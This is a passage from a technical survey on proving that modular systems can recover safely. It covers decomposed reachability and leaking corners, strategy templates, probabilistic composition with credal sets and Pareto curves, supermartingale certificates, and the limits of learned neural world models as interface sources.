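Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, reduce the number of dimensions by splitting a system into self-contained subsystems. These may share state variables and inputs, but each must evolve without information from the others' private variables. Their simplest example is a car with constant speed v:

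p_x′ = v·cos θ, p_y′ = v·sin θ, θ′ = ω,

where p_x and p_y give its position, θ its heading and ω the turn rate that the driver chooses. One subsystem contains p_x and θ, and the other contains p_y and θ. The method computes a two-dimensional set for each, extends both sets to three dimensions, and takes their intersection or union.

Without disturbances, whether this gives the right answer depends on the task and on whether the subsystems share inputs.

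| Task | Shared inputs | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach every subsystem's target at once | Not possible from the subsystem sets | Exact |
| Reach at least one subsystem's target | Exact | Exact |
| Keep at least one subsystem out of its danger zone | Exact | Exact |
| Keep every subsystem out of its danger zone | Not possible from the subsystem sets | Exact |

Avoiding an obstacle belongs in the third row, because a car misses a box if either of its coordinates is outside the box's range. Recovery belongs in the first row, because every module must be safe at the same time. The method therefore works for avoiding obstacles with a shared input but not for recovery.

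Joint recovery requires a single input that works for both module 1 and module 2. The subsystem sets show only that each module has some input that works for it, and these inputs may differ. The corresponding step is valid for "or", so the second row is exact.

Where the method applies, it is much faster than the full calculation. For the car avoiding a square obstacle, with 251 grid points per dimension, the full calculation took about 80 minutes on a desktop computer and the decomposed one about 30 seconds. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to two quadrotor models for which, as far as they knew, nobody had been able to compute exact sets. A six-dimensional model of an acrobatic quadrotor splits into two four-dimensional subsystems that share both thrusts, and they computed the states from which it cannot avoid an obstacle. A ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor near hover splits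 into subsystems of four, four and two dimensions with no common inputs, and they could compute the states from which it can reach a target region.

Even with separate inputs, subsystems may each be able to reach their targets before a deadline but not at the same time. One module might pass through its safe set at minute 5 and another at minute 10, without ever being safe together. An interface that reports only the states from which each subsystem can reach its target at some time before the deadline would miss this problem. Chen and colleagues solve it by computing the sets of such states for each exact time, combining the sets that belong to the same time, and then taking the union over all times. An interface for modules that cannot stay safe once they return would also need to report a separate set for each time.

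If subsystems with separate inputs share a disturbance, the result is no longer exact. The method may miss some recoverable states, but every state it reports as recoverable is recoverable.

### Leaking corners

If engineers intersect the subsystem sets when the inputs are shared, the result includes states from which joint recovery is impossible. These errors are called "leaking corners" in the literature. For the pair with limited input, intersecting the two sets gives the whole rectangle, including two opposite corners filled by unrecoverable states.

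One way to find leaking corners is to have each module report its admissible inputs, the ones that keep its own recovery possible. A state where the modules share no admissible input is not recoverable. Suppose the pair's controller holds each input for half a minute. At (0.9, −0.4), module 1 stays recoverable only if the input u is below −0.75, and module 2 only if u is above 0.68, so no input keeps both recoverable.

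A single comparison can miss some unrecoverable states. At (0.5, −0.2), module 1 requires u below 0.27 and module 2 requires u above 0.05, so an input of 0.15 satisfies both. But every input in this overlap leads, half a minute later, to a state where the admissible ranges no longer overlap. The repair therefore has to repeat the comparison. Each round removes the states from which no common input leads to a remaining state, and the process stops when a round removes nothing.

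The repeated comparison works with joint states, which brings back some of the computation that decomposition was meant to avoid. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) limits this computation by correcting only the affected region. According to the paper, an earlier method based on admissible inputs handles only one scalar input and one kind of decomposition. The new method covers inputs with several components. It uses a condition on the value functions that every leaking corner must satisfy, then recomputes the full-dimensional values locally. The results are accurate even if the method has not identified every leaking corner in advance.

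Another approach is to stop the subsystems from sharing inputs. *Overapproximating the Reachable Sets of LTI Systems Through a Similarity Transformation* (Kaynama and Oishi, 2010) changes the coordinates of a linear system so that its subsystems have separate inputs and are only weakly coupled. Intersecting the subsystems' reachable sets then gives an over-approximation of the true reachable set. This is enough to avoid a danger but, as with over-approximate models, not to prove recovery.

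### Why one strategy is not enough

A module's builder might prefer to publish a single recovery strategy, which is simpler than a set of admissible inputs. One strategy per module is enough when the modules have separate inputs and are not coupled, but when they share an input, publishing only one strategy per module can make a recoverable system look unrecoverable.

Suppose module 1 publishes u = −2·x₁ and module 2 publishes u = −3·x₂, each of which works for its own module alone. At (0.2, 0.1), these strategies give −0.4 and −0.3, so an engineer who had only the strategies would find a conflict over the shared input. But module 1 can tolerate any permitted input for the next half minute, and module 2 can tolerate any input from −0.90 to 0.27. The joint strategy u = 4·x₁ − 9·x₂ gives −0.1, which both modules can tolerate, and it brings x₁ and x₂ to zero without exceeding the limit on u.

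For modules that share an input, the exact interface is the set U(x, T) of input signals that bring a module in state x to its safe set at time T. If no disturbances act and the modules affect each other only through the input, they can recover together at time T exactly when their sets have at least one signal in common. A single strategy gives only one signal from this set for each state. The set plays the same role as the continuations did for discrete modules, where a system could return if one sequence of actions suited both a module and its surroundings.

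A module can rarely list all these signals, so its interface will usually contain an approximation. As with a list of the controller's options, the approximation may omit signals that work but must not include any that don't. When disturbances act, the interface has to replace fixed signals with strategies that respond to the disturbances.

The interface must also specify which choices the controller can't postpone forever, because a controller can choose an admissible input at every step and still never recover. For example, if a stopped pump can always be restarted after waiting another minute, then "wait" is always admissible, but a controller that always waits never restarts the pump.

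### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, provide a compact way to do this for finite systems. They model control as a game on a graph whose states are divided between the controller and the environment, as in module checking. A strategy template describes infinitely many winning strategies through three kinds of condition on the controller's moves:

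- Unsafe moves, which it must never make.
- Co-live moves, which it may make only finitely many times.
- Live groups. If play keeps returning to states where a group's moves begin, the controller must keep making at least one of those moves.

A recovery template for a stopped pump might mark "start without water" as unsafe and put "restart" in a live group. The controller may then wait any number of times before restarting, for example while another station uses the generator, but it cannot wait forever. A published strategy of restarting at once would not allow the stations to take turns using the generator.

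If the goal is to visit the safe set again and again, the algorithm first finds the states from which the controller can achieve this and marks every move out of them as unsafe. It then works backwards from the safe set, at each stage adding the states from which play must reach those already covered, whatever either player does. The controller's moves into this enlarged set form a live group, and the algorithm repeats until it has covered every state. In the worst case, this takes no longer than the standard algorithm for finding one strategy.

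To pursue several goals at once, the controller follows all their templates together. This works unless the templates conflict, for example if every move out of some state is unsafe or co-live. The algorithm then requires play to eventually stop visiting such states, and computes new templates. Templates also help when an actuator fails. An engineer marks the lost moves as unsafe, and if this creates no conflict, a new strategy can be computed in time proportional to the number of moves.

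Anand and colleagues tested their tool, PeSTel, on more than 1,400 games with several goals, and it found every state from which the controller could win. When the goals arrived one at a time, PeSTel took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for an established algorithm that starts again each time. They also removed random moves from over 200 games to imitate failed actuators. Most of these games produced no conflict even when 30% of the at-risk moves were removed, and the conflicts that arose involved few states.

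Only the templates for staying safe capture every winning strategy. For example, a controller can win by stepping in only when its environment doesn't bring the system back, but the template excludes this strategy if the controller might never need to make the live move. Such omissions can make compatible goals look incompatible. In one of Anand and colleagues' examples, the combined templates suggest that the controller cannot win from any state, although it can win from all of them by staying in one state forever. The errors are false alarms, so any strategy that PeSTel returns is correct.

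A larger limitation for modular world models is that all the templates refer to one game graph. Anand and colleagues combine several goals for the same system, not several modules with their own states. Using their method for two stations would require building the graph of joint states first, which causes the growth in size that modular checking is meant to avoid. Templates do make replacements easy to compare on a given graph. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024), which extends the method to games with random moves, notes that adding conditions to a template never makes it more permissive. If every condition in a new template appears in the old one, the new template allows every strategy the old one did.

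## Probabilities of recovery

The methods so far require a recovery strategy to work despite every possible disturbance. The valve with grit in it failed the test for enforceable return because it might jam on every attempt. But if each attempt opens the valve with probability 0.5 and the crew can always release a jam, it will open within ten attempts with probability 0.999. Guaranteed-safe AI calls for bounds of this kind. A modular proof can provide them only if the interfaces contain enough information to combine the modules' probabilities into one for the whole system.

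### Modules that run side by side

Suppose stations A and B each recover from a blackout with probability 0.9. These two numbers do not determine the probability that both recover. It is 0.9 if the stations always fail together and 0.8 if they never do. It is 0.81 only if the failures are independent. For n modules with failure probabilities f₁, …, fₙ,

1 − (f₁ + … + fₙ) ≤ P(all recover) ≤ 1 − (the largest fₖ).

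The effect of dependence varies with the requirement.

| Requirement | Failures never coincide | Independent failures | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two stations recover (0.9 each) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| At least one of the two recovers | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All of ten modules recover (0.99 each) | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| At least one of the ten recovers | 1 | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | 0.99 |

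If every module has to recover, a proof can assume the worst dependence between failures and still give nearly the same bound as independence, provided the failure probabilities add up to a small total. For ten modules that each recover with probability 0.99, this assumption lowers the bound only from 0.904 to 0.90. For a hundred such modules, the worst-case bound is zero, while independence would give 0.37.

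Suppose either of two backup controllers can save the system, and each fails 10% of the time. The risk that both fail is 1% if their failures are independent and 10% if they always coincide. With ten backups that each fail 1% of the time, the risk is 10⁻²⁰ if failures are independent and 1% if they always coincide. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore most dangerous where engineers rely on backup modules.

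### Stating dependence at the interface

Failures often coincide because they have a common cause. Suppose one blackout in ten happens during a storm, and each station recovers with probability 0.45 in a storm and 0.95 otherwise. Each still recovers with probability 0.9 overall. If nothing else links the failures, both stations recover with probability

0.1 × 0.45² + 0.9 × 0.95² ≈ 0.83,

and both fail with probability 0.0325, more than three times the figure for independent failures. To support this calculation, each interface has to list the storm and give a separate probability for each kind of weather.

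Formal models of random modules usually assume some independence. When Capucci and Myers run two random machines side by side, they multiply the probabilities of the machines' next states. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) does the same when two modules take a step together. This makes only the randomness within one step independent. Modules can still become dependent by affecting each other or by responding to a third module, so an engineer can model the storm as a module whose output reaches both stations. If the engineer leaves out the storm, the stations' failures are unrelated in the model.

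A proof can also use a weaker assumption than independence. If A recovers with probability at least 0.9, and B does too whatever has happened to A, then both recover with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The interface can include B's guarantee without describing A, but B's builder has to prove it for every condition A might be in.

Mertens and colleagues use contracts in which both the assumption and the guarantee are bounds on probabilities. In their example, a sender transmits a message through a broadcast channel to a receiver:

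- The sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If collisions have probability below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If the broadcast has probability at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

Their rule combines these statements into a guarantee of at least 0.7 for the whole system, without constructing the joint model. The proof must cover strategies that depend on the states of all three modules. A choice that depends on the sender's state looks random from the receiver's side, so the receiver's guarantee must also hold for randomised strategies. Mertens and colleagues formalise this by using conditional probabilities to translate each joint strategy into one for a single module.

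### Modules entered one after another

Many recoveries proceed in stages, such as finding a fault, isolating it and restarting a pump. Each stage can be modelled as a Markov decision process, in which a controller chooses an action in each state and that action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. Modellers connect the stages by giving each one entrances and exits.

Suppose a module has two exits and two strategies. Strategy s reaches exit 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. Strategy t reaches each exit with probability 0.5. Which strategy is better depends on how likely the later stages are to succeed from each exit.

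| Strategy | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Overall success if later stages succeed with 0.5 and 0.9 | Overall success if later stages succeed with 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

If the later stages succeed with probability w₁ from exit 1 and w₂ from exit 2, t is better exactly when w₂ exceeds 0.8·w₁. The module's builder usually doesn't know w₁ and w₂. If the interface listed only t because t always gets out of the module, the chance of recovery in the last column would fall from 0.81 to 0.50.

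The interface therefore needs the module's Pareto curve, which is the set of achievable exit probabilities where no strategy can raise one without lowering another. Strategies may randomise, so the curve also includes points between s and t. Choosing between s and t with a fair coin reaches the exits with probabilities 0.7 and 0.25, so a third strategy with 0.7 and 0.2 is unnecessary, even though neither s nor t alone is at least as good at both exits. The interface can list only the curve's corners, because at least one of them is optimal for any weighting of the exits.

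### String diagrams and Pareto curves

*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) gives a systematic way to assemble such modules. A string diagram is a mathematically precise drawing in which boxes stand for modules and wires lead from exits to entrances. Wires may run in both directions, so a later stage can send the system back to an earlier one. The method is exact but must list every deterministic strategy of every module, which quickly becomes infeasible.

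*Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) approximates the curves instead. For each module, the algorithm chooses weights for the exits and finds the best strategy for those weights. This gives a point that the module can achieve and a line that no strategy can cross. After several choices of weights, the true curve lies in a narrow gap between the points and the lines. The algorithm then replaces the module with a tiny one that has a single action for each corner of the approximate curve, joins it to its neighbours and repeats the calculation.

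They tested the method on artificial models, mostly mazes of rooms in which the agent sometimes drifts off course and can fall into holes. For a chain of 2,000 large rooms with 21 million states, checking the whole model took 258 seconds and checking it by parts took 22. For a one-way grid of 100 by 100 rooms with 110 million states, checking the whole model exceeded the 16-gigabyte memory limit, but checking it by parts took 32 seconds. Much of the saving comes from repeated modules, since the chain contains only six different ones and the grid fourteen.

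The method becomes slow when modules have more than three exits, because the curve becomes a higher-dimensional surface. On a grid of small rooms with two-way doors and only 850,000 states, the whole-model check took 19 seconds, while the modular check had not finished after 15 minutes.

Loops can also magnify small errors. Suppose a restart attempt succeeds with probability q, leads to another attempt with probability 0.99 and otherwise ruins the pump. The chance of eventual success is q/(1 − 0.99). If the interface places q between 0.001 and 0.009, that chance lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Watanabe and colleagues give an example with these numbers, in which an error of 0.008 in one module becomes 0.8 in the whole system. A small absolute error is therefore not enough for a module that may retry many times, and its interface has to bound the ratio of the probability of success to that of permanent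 failure.

Often only part of a curve is needed. In *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching*, Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) first estimate the chance of success from each exit, then optimise the module using only those estimates as weights. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.3, a strategy with exit probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.54, while one with 0.2 and 0.7 scores 0.37. The algorithm stores the resulting bounds and may reuse them when an identical module appears elsewhere with similar weights, such as 0.75 and 0.3. A module's owner could also answer queries about particular weights without publishing the whole curve.

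One variant of the algorithm solved a chain with 37 million states in 8 seconds, while solving the whole model at once ran out of memory. But for small modules, looking up stored bounds often took as long as solving the module again, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to finish.

String diagrams cover sequential composition because only one module is active at a time. The modules' state counts therefore add instead of multiplying, and once the system leaves a module, later stages depend only on which exit it took. When two stations run side by side, station A keeps changing while station B recovers. The result depends on both states, the timing of events and any dependence between failures, none of which appears in two separate lists of exit probabilities. Watanabe and colleagues describe an extension to parallel composition as challenging future work. Their method therefore suits the alternative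 modes that ARIA wants to combine, but not systems that run side by side.

The calculation also assumes that every outcome is either the controller's choice or a random event with a known probability. A disturbance without a known probability would have to be modeled as an opponent's move, but these models do not include an opponent.

### Return with probability one

Some requirements don't need exact probabilities. Van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, ask whether a controller can visit a set of marked states infinitely often with probability one. If the marked states are the safe ones, this means the system returns to safety again and again. The valve with grit in it has this property, although return is not enforceable.

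For this purpose, a module's interface must list, for each entrance, the sets of exits that a strategy can lead to without any risk of getting stuck inside. It must also record whether each such strategy has a positive chance of visiting a marked state on the way. Van der Vegt and colleagues proved that this information is necessary and sufficient.

The yes-or-no entry detects a probabilistic version of circular recovery promises. Two modules may each always reach an exit but still send the system back and forth forever without making it safe. If each round trip has a positive chance of passing through a safe state, a system that keeps repeating the trip will eventually reach one with probability 1. The number of exit sets can double with each extra exit, but van der Vegt and colleagues give a faster algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It queries each module only for the largest usable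 set among the exits still allowed.

This reasoning fails if the chance of success shrinks too quickly. Suppose wear reduces the valve's chance of opening to 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/(n + 1)² on the nth. Every attempt has some chance of working, but the probability that the valve ever opens is 1/2. A finite model with fixed probabilities cannot represent this decline, so a module builder who merges all levels of wear into one state could wrongly certify the valve.

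### Supermartingale certificates

For systems with continuous states, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It shows that a system probably reaches a target without first entering a forbidden region. For recovery, the target is the safe set and the forbidden region contains irreparable damage. The certificate is a continuous function V of the state that satisfies, for some λ > 1 and ε > 0,

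V ≥ 0 everywhere,

V ≤ 1 at every starting state,

V ≥ λ in the forbidden region,

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state) − ε outside the safe set, wherever V ≤ λ.

The system then reaches the safe set without entering the forbidden region with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. V is never negative and its average never rises, so V can grow from 1 to λ in at most a fraction 1/λ of runs. In the remaining runs, V cannot keep falling on average forever, so the system reaches the safe set. This certificate restricts what happens outside the safe set, as a proof of recovery requires, whereas a certificate for staying safe does not.

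A flooded pump pit shows the calculation. The water is 1 metre deep, and each hour it falls by a metre with probability 3/4 or rises by a metre with probability 1/4. The station is safe when the pit is empty, and the motor is beyond repair if the water reaches 5 metres. At depth x, let V = 2^(x−1), which is 1 at the start and 16 at 5 metres. The expected value of V after an hour is

(3/4)·(V/2) + (1/4)·(2V) = (7/8)·V,

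so V falls by an eighth on average. The certificate proves that the station recovers with probability at least 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. The true value is 0.992.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, sharpened the bound. If V shrinks by a factor γ on average at each step and the system needs at least N steps to reach the forbidden region, the probability of success is at least

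1 − γ^N/λ.

The water needs at least four hours to reach 5 metres, so the bound for the pump pit rises to 0.963. In one of their examples, with λ = 100, the bound rises from 0.99 to 0.9987. The difference matters when a recovery has many stages. Over ten stages, 0.99 per stage gives 0.904 overall, while 0.9987 gives 0.987.

One method divides a task into stages, trains a neural controller and a certificate for each, and multiplies the certificates' probability bounds along a path from start to goal. The stages don't have to be independent, because each bound holds from every state in which the stage can begin, whatever happened earlier. The interface between two stages therefore has to describe the whole region where one ends and the next begins.

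In the test task, a robot must cross nine rooms without touching the walls while random noise disturbs its movement. The 2022 method could not prove any bound for the whole task. The new method found a three-stage route with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to a weak but proved bound of about 33%. The new method needs a bounded state space, known dynamics and a known noise distribution. It also assumes that the noise is independent from one step to the next, so a fault that persists must be part of the state.

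The certificates of modules that run side by side can be added. Expected values add even when the modules depend on each other, so V_A + V_B also falls on average if each certificate remains valid whatever the other module does. With λ = 10 for both, the sum starts at 2 or less and reaches 10 if either module enters its forbidden region. The probability of either module doing so is at most 0.2, which gives the same worst-case bound of 0.8 as before. The sum does not show that both modules will be safe at the same moment.

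### Uncertain probabilities and credal sets

The probabilities may be uncertain. In its 2024 call, ARIA therefore asks for descriptions that define a whole class of probabilistic models, with a bound on harm that holds for every model in the class. As a baseline, ARIA suggests credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, meaning that every mixture of a set's members is also in the set. If a pump restarts with a probability somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95, its credal set contains all the distributions in that range, and a proof of recovery has to use 0.85. The range from 0.8 to 0.9 for two stations also comes from a credal set, which contains every joint distribution in which each station recovers with probability 0.9.

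Combining the credal sets of separate modules is difficult, partly because the modules may share an unknown. Suppose station A can restart only when the river is high and station B only when it is low. The stations try to restart in different weeks, and each week the river is high with the same unknown probability p, between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise low. If the weeks are independent, both stations restart with probability p·(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. But if each interface gives only its own station's range of probabilities, 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case appears to be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

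Mertens and colleagues keep track of shared unknowns by writing transition probabilities as formulas in named parameters, which several modules can use. This makes checking harder. Common properties take polynomial time to check when the probabilities are fixed, but no polynomial-time method is known for proving that a bound holds for all parameter values. One of their rules simplifies the proof when every module responds to a parameter in the same direction. If raising the parameter never reduces the chance of success in any module, it never reduces it for the whole system, so a proof has to check only the lowest value. The rule doesn't apply to the river, because a higher p helps A and harms B.

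Convexity creates another difficulty, because a mixture of independent distributions may not be independent. Suppose the two stations' success probabilities are completely unknown but their failures are independent. Then at least one of two probabilities, that both recover or that neither does, is at most 1/4. An equal mixture of "both certainly recover" and "both certainly fail" violates this guarantee, because it gives each outcome probability 1/2. Any convex set that contains all the independent combinations also contains this mixture, so the guarantee doesn't hold for the whole set. A lower bound on the probability of a single event still holds, because mixing can't take that probability below the lowest unmixed value. But ARIA's specification language also allows statements joined by "or", and these may not hold after mixing.

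The interface must also specify whether an unknown probability can change in response to other modules. Suppose a pipe bursts if exactly one of two stations, A and B, restarts, and each restarts with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If both probabilities are fixed in advance and the outcomes are independent, the risk of a burst is at most 0.52. If B's probability can be 0.4 after A restarts and 0.6 after A fails to restart, the risk can reach 0.6. An engineer who doesn't know which case applies has to use the higher figure.

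## Whether learned world models can supply the information

The examples so far assume that someone can write down each module's states, inputs and outputs. Many world models now come from machine learning. Some are neural networks trained on observations, and others are programs written by an AI system. A neural network can model things that nobody knows how to describe in equations, such as what a camera will show next, but its internal variables have no stated meaning. The programs have named variables and explicit rules, but they can model only what the AI system could specify.

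### Latent states and learned dynamics

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual structure of a neural world model. An encoder e compresses the history h of observations and actions into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. The learned dynamics p then predict how the latent state changes after an action a:

zₜ = e(hₜ) and zₜ₊₁ ∼ p( · | zₜ, aₜ).

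The model forecasts several steps ahead by applying the dynamics to its own predictions. Training determines what each number in z represents, and the numbers are usually unlabeled.

Suppose an engineer trains such a model on camera footage of the two pumping stations that share a generator and a main. Any number in z may depend on both pumps, the generator and the main, and the dynamics update all the numbers together. The model as a whole has inputs and outputs, but it has no marked boundary inside it between station A and station B. The engineer therefore has nowhere to attach a statement such as "station A keeps the generator until its pump is running".

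The latent state may also omit information that a recovery proof depends on. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, a model trained to predict the next hour's water supply could assign the same latent state to a full fuel store and an empty one, because the difference doesn't matter until a pump has to restart.

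### Models with separate modules

Object-centric models divide the latent state into slots, one for each object. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that modelling every pairwise interaction takes much more computation as the number of objects grows, since 10 objects form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. It also notes that the approach assumes the environment divides cleanly into objects, which is doubtful for something like the water in a shared main.

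Slots help with new combinations of familiar things. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tested models with questions about synthetic images. Object-centric models did better on the harder tests and when data or computation was limited, while conventional models could catch up on easier tests given more of both. But these tests concern recognising a scene, and an interface also has to describe how the parts of the scene affect one another.

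*BRICKS-WM* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural model built around an explicit interface. The model has an agent module for the body that the controller moves and a background module for everything else. At each step, the agent module computes its next state from its own state and the action, then sends the background module a short signal. The background module computes its next state from only its own state and that signal. A training penalty limits how much information the signal can carry, which makes it less likely to include details of the agent's body.

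Zhang and colleagues tested whether a trained background module still works with a new agent. They froze the module's core dynamics and trained new agent-side components for simulated bodies that walk, run or hop.

| Background module from | New task | Score | Two conventional models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | Walker, running | 746 | 636 and 662 |
| Walker, walking | Hopper, hopping | 321 | 281 and 194 |
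| Walker, running | Hopper, hopping | 97 | 281 and 194 |
| Cheetah, running | Walker, running | 318 | 636 and 662 |

Reuse worked well between two tasks for the same body and unreliably between different bodies.

This design is of limited use for recovery because its signal runs only from agent to background. Zhang and colleagues left out the reverse direction because it would tie the modules too closely together, and they acknowledge that the omission may be a problem where influence runs strongly both ways. Modeling the stations' standoff, in which each waits for the other, requires signals in both directions.

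The other limitation is the condition for reuse. Zhang and colleagues prove that the background module behaves as before if the new agent's signals have the same distribution as the old agent's, given comparable histories. Recovery is likely to break this contract's assumption that the distributions match, because a restart after a blackout sends out surges that are rare or absent in normal operation.

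Even modules with separate slots can influence each other in undeclared ways. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives each object its own position, size and appearance variables. The model reconstructed unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour as accurately as familiar ones. But averaged over 39 contacts, an object's variables began to change up to ten frames before a robot arm touched it. Controllers trained on the model learned to reach the object but struggled to grasp and lift it, and did worse than controllers trained on a conventional model. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that the interference contributed to the poorer performance.

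The separation therefore held for new colours and shapes but failed when objects interacted. An interface specifying that the arm affects the object only on contact would have misdescribed the learned module, even though it was correct for the real object.

### How prediction errors grow

Suppose a model's error in a single step is at most ε, and one step of its dynamics multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, which is called a Lipschitz constant. If eₖ bounds the distance between the predicted and real states after k steps, then

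eₖ₊₁ = L·eₖ + ε.

If the starting state is correct, the bound after n steps is ε·(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), or n·ε if L is 1. With ε = 0.01, the bounds after 20 steps are as follows.

| L | Bound after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 1.87 |

With L = 0.8, the bound never exceeds 0.05, however long the prediction. With L = 1.2, it keeps growing and stays below 0.5 for only the first 13 steps. So if the model predicts that a station will be 0.5 units inside its safe set after 20 steps, the bound is small enough to prove recovery with L = 0.8 but not with L = 1.2.

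Connecting modules can make errors grow even when each module's errors would shrink on its own. Suppose each of two modules multiplies its own error by 0.8, adds 0.3 times its neighbour's, and introduces a new error of up to 0.01 at each step. Equal existing errors then grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, and the error bound after 20 steps is 0.57, compared with 0.049 if the modules were not connected. The small-gain condition, applied to prediction errors, rules out this kind of growth. To check it, each interface therefore has to expose the module's one-step error and its sensitivity to its own state and to each input.

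A controller that keeps correcting towards a target can bring L below 1 even if errors would grow without it. L therefore depends on the controller and, like a gain, has to be stated separately for a backup controller. For a latent state, the interface also has to include a limit on how much the decoder, which turns latent states back into physical quantities, can magnify an error. Without that limit, an error of 0.01 in z could correspond to a pressure error of any size.

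### Gains from network verification

Software tools can prove bounds on a neural network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, used such tools to find gains for learned modules. Their examples are platoons of vehicles, formations of drones and small power grids. Each module i has one network for its dynamics and another for a Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which measures its deviation from the target. For every state in a bounded region, the tools have to prove that

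Vᵢ(predicted next state) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ·Vⱼ(current state) + ψ·|dᵢ| − δᵢ,

where γᵢⱼ is the gain from module j to module i, dᵢ is an outside disturbance and δᵢ is a margin for model error. The sum includes module i itself. If every module's gains add up to less than 1, deviations shrink and disturbances don't grow as they pass through the network. Training adjusts the gains and the functions together. When the verifier finds a state that violates the inequality, the procedure adds similar states to the training data and tries again.

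The method produces the list of gains that a modular proof needs, and it can reuse certificates for identical modules. With reuse, training and verification took about 18 minutes for a platoon of 50 vehicles, nearly the same as for one of 10. Training and verifying every module of the larger platoon separately didn't finish within four hours. The original neural controller amplified one disturbance by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next, and retraining reduced that factor to 0.993. An earlier method, *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023), needed the exact equations of motion and did not verify the functions it learned.

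The proof covers the real system only if δᵢ is large enough. Zhou and colleagues measure the model's error on a grid of test points and then allow for what might happen between the points:

ε = (largest error on the grid) + ½·(L_real + L_model)·(diagonal of a grid cell).

If the largest measured error is 0.002, the diagonal is 0.01, and L_model and L_real are both 1.2, then ε is 0.014. If L_real is 3 instead, ε is 0.023. Tools can compute L_model from the network, but Zhou and colleagues assume that L_real is known from physics. Test data alone can't supply it, because the real system might behave differently between two test points. The grid can also require a lot of computation, since a module that depends on five variables needs ten billion points at 100 per variable.

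The margin also means that a certificate of this form can prove return only to a region around the target. At the target, with no disturbance, every V is zero, so the right-hand side equals −δᵢ and the inequality can't hold. A less accurate model needs a larger region. Returning to the region is enough for recovery if the region lies inside the safe set.

These modules use physical variables, such as a vehicle's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, so their gains refer to quantities engineers can measure. The same calculation on an unnamed latent state would give valid numbers, but no one could compare them with another team's.

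### Networks that satisfy an interface condition by design

Some architectures guarantee an interface condition whatever the training data. A port-Hamiltonian network, such as the one in *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025), learns a module's stored energy H and its dynamics in the form

x′ = (J − R)·∇H + G·u, with output y = Gᵀ·∇H.

Here u is the input, J is a matrix that moves energy around inside the module, R is one that dissipates it, and G connects the module to its surroundings. The architecture forces J to be antisymmetric and R never to add energy. It follows that

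H′ ≤ y·u,

so the stored energy can't rise faster than the connections supply it. Engineers call this property passivity.

A system composed of passive modules is also passive. For example, if two passive modules exchange signals so that u₁ = −y₂ and u₂ = y₁, their power terms, −y₁·y₂ and y₂·y₁, cancel, so the total energy never rises. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) states the general rule that the energy of a connected system is the sum of its modules' energies. *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2026) extends passivity guarantees to systems with random noise.

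*Neural Port-Hamiltonian Differential Algebraic Equations for Compositional Learning of Electrical Networks* (Neary, Tsao and Topcu, 2024) trains models of ten generation units separately, then connects them in new arrangements to predict the behaviour of larger simulated grids without further training. The method takes the wiring as given and learns only how the components behave. This suits a power grid, where engineers have the circuit diagram, better than a scene where nobody knows which objects interact.

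A module whose energy never rises may still fail to recover. It can oscillate forever if it dissipates nothing, or settle in the wrong energy minimum if it has several. *Structure- and Stability-Preserving Learning of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nghiem, 2026) presents a method that preserves the stability of several separate equilibria. This makes the model more realistic, since a pumping station can be stable both when running and when stopped. But if a stable equilibrium lies outside the safe set, a station that settles there can leave only with outside help. The interface must therefore also list the equilibria and the inputs that can move the module from one to another.

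### Statistical error bounds

An engineer can estimate how often the model is wrong without knowing the real system's Lipschitz constant. Suppose 3,000 independent test transitions all have errors below 0.01. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of transitions from the same distribution have larger errors. If every step of a 20-step recovery also follows that distribution, the chance of a larger error in at least one step is below 2%.

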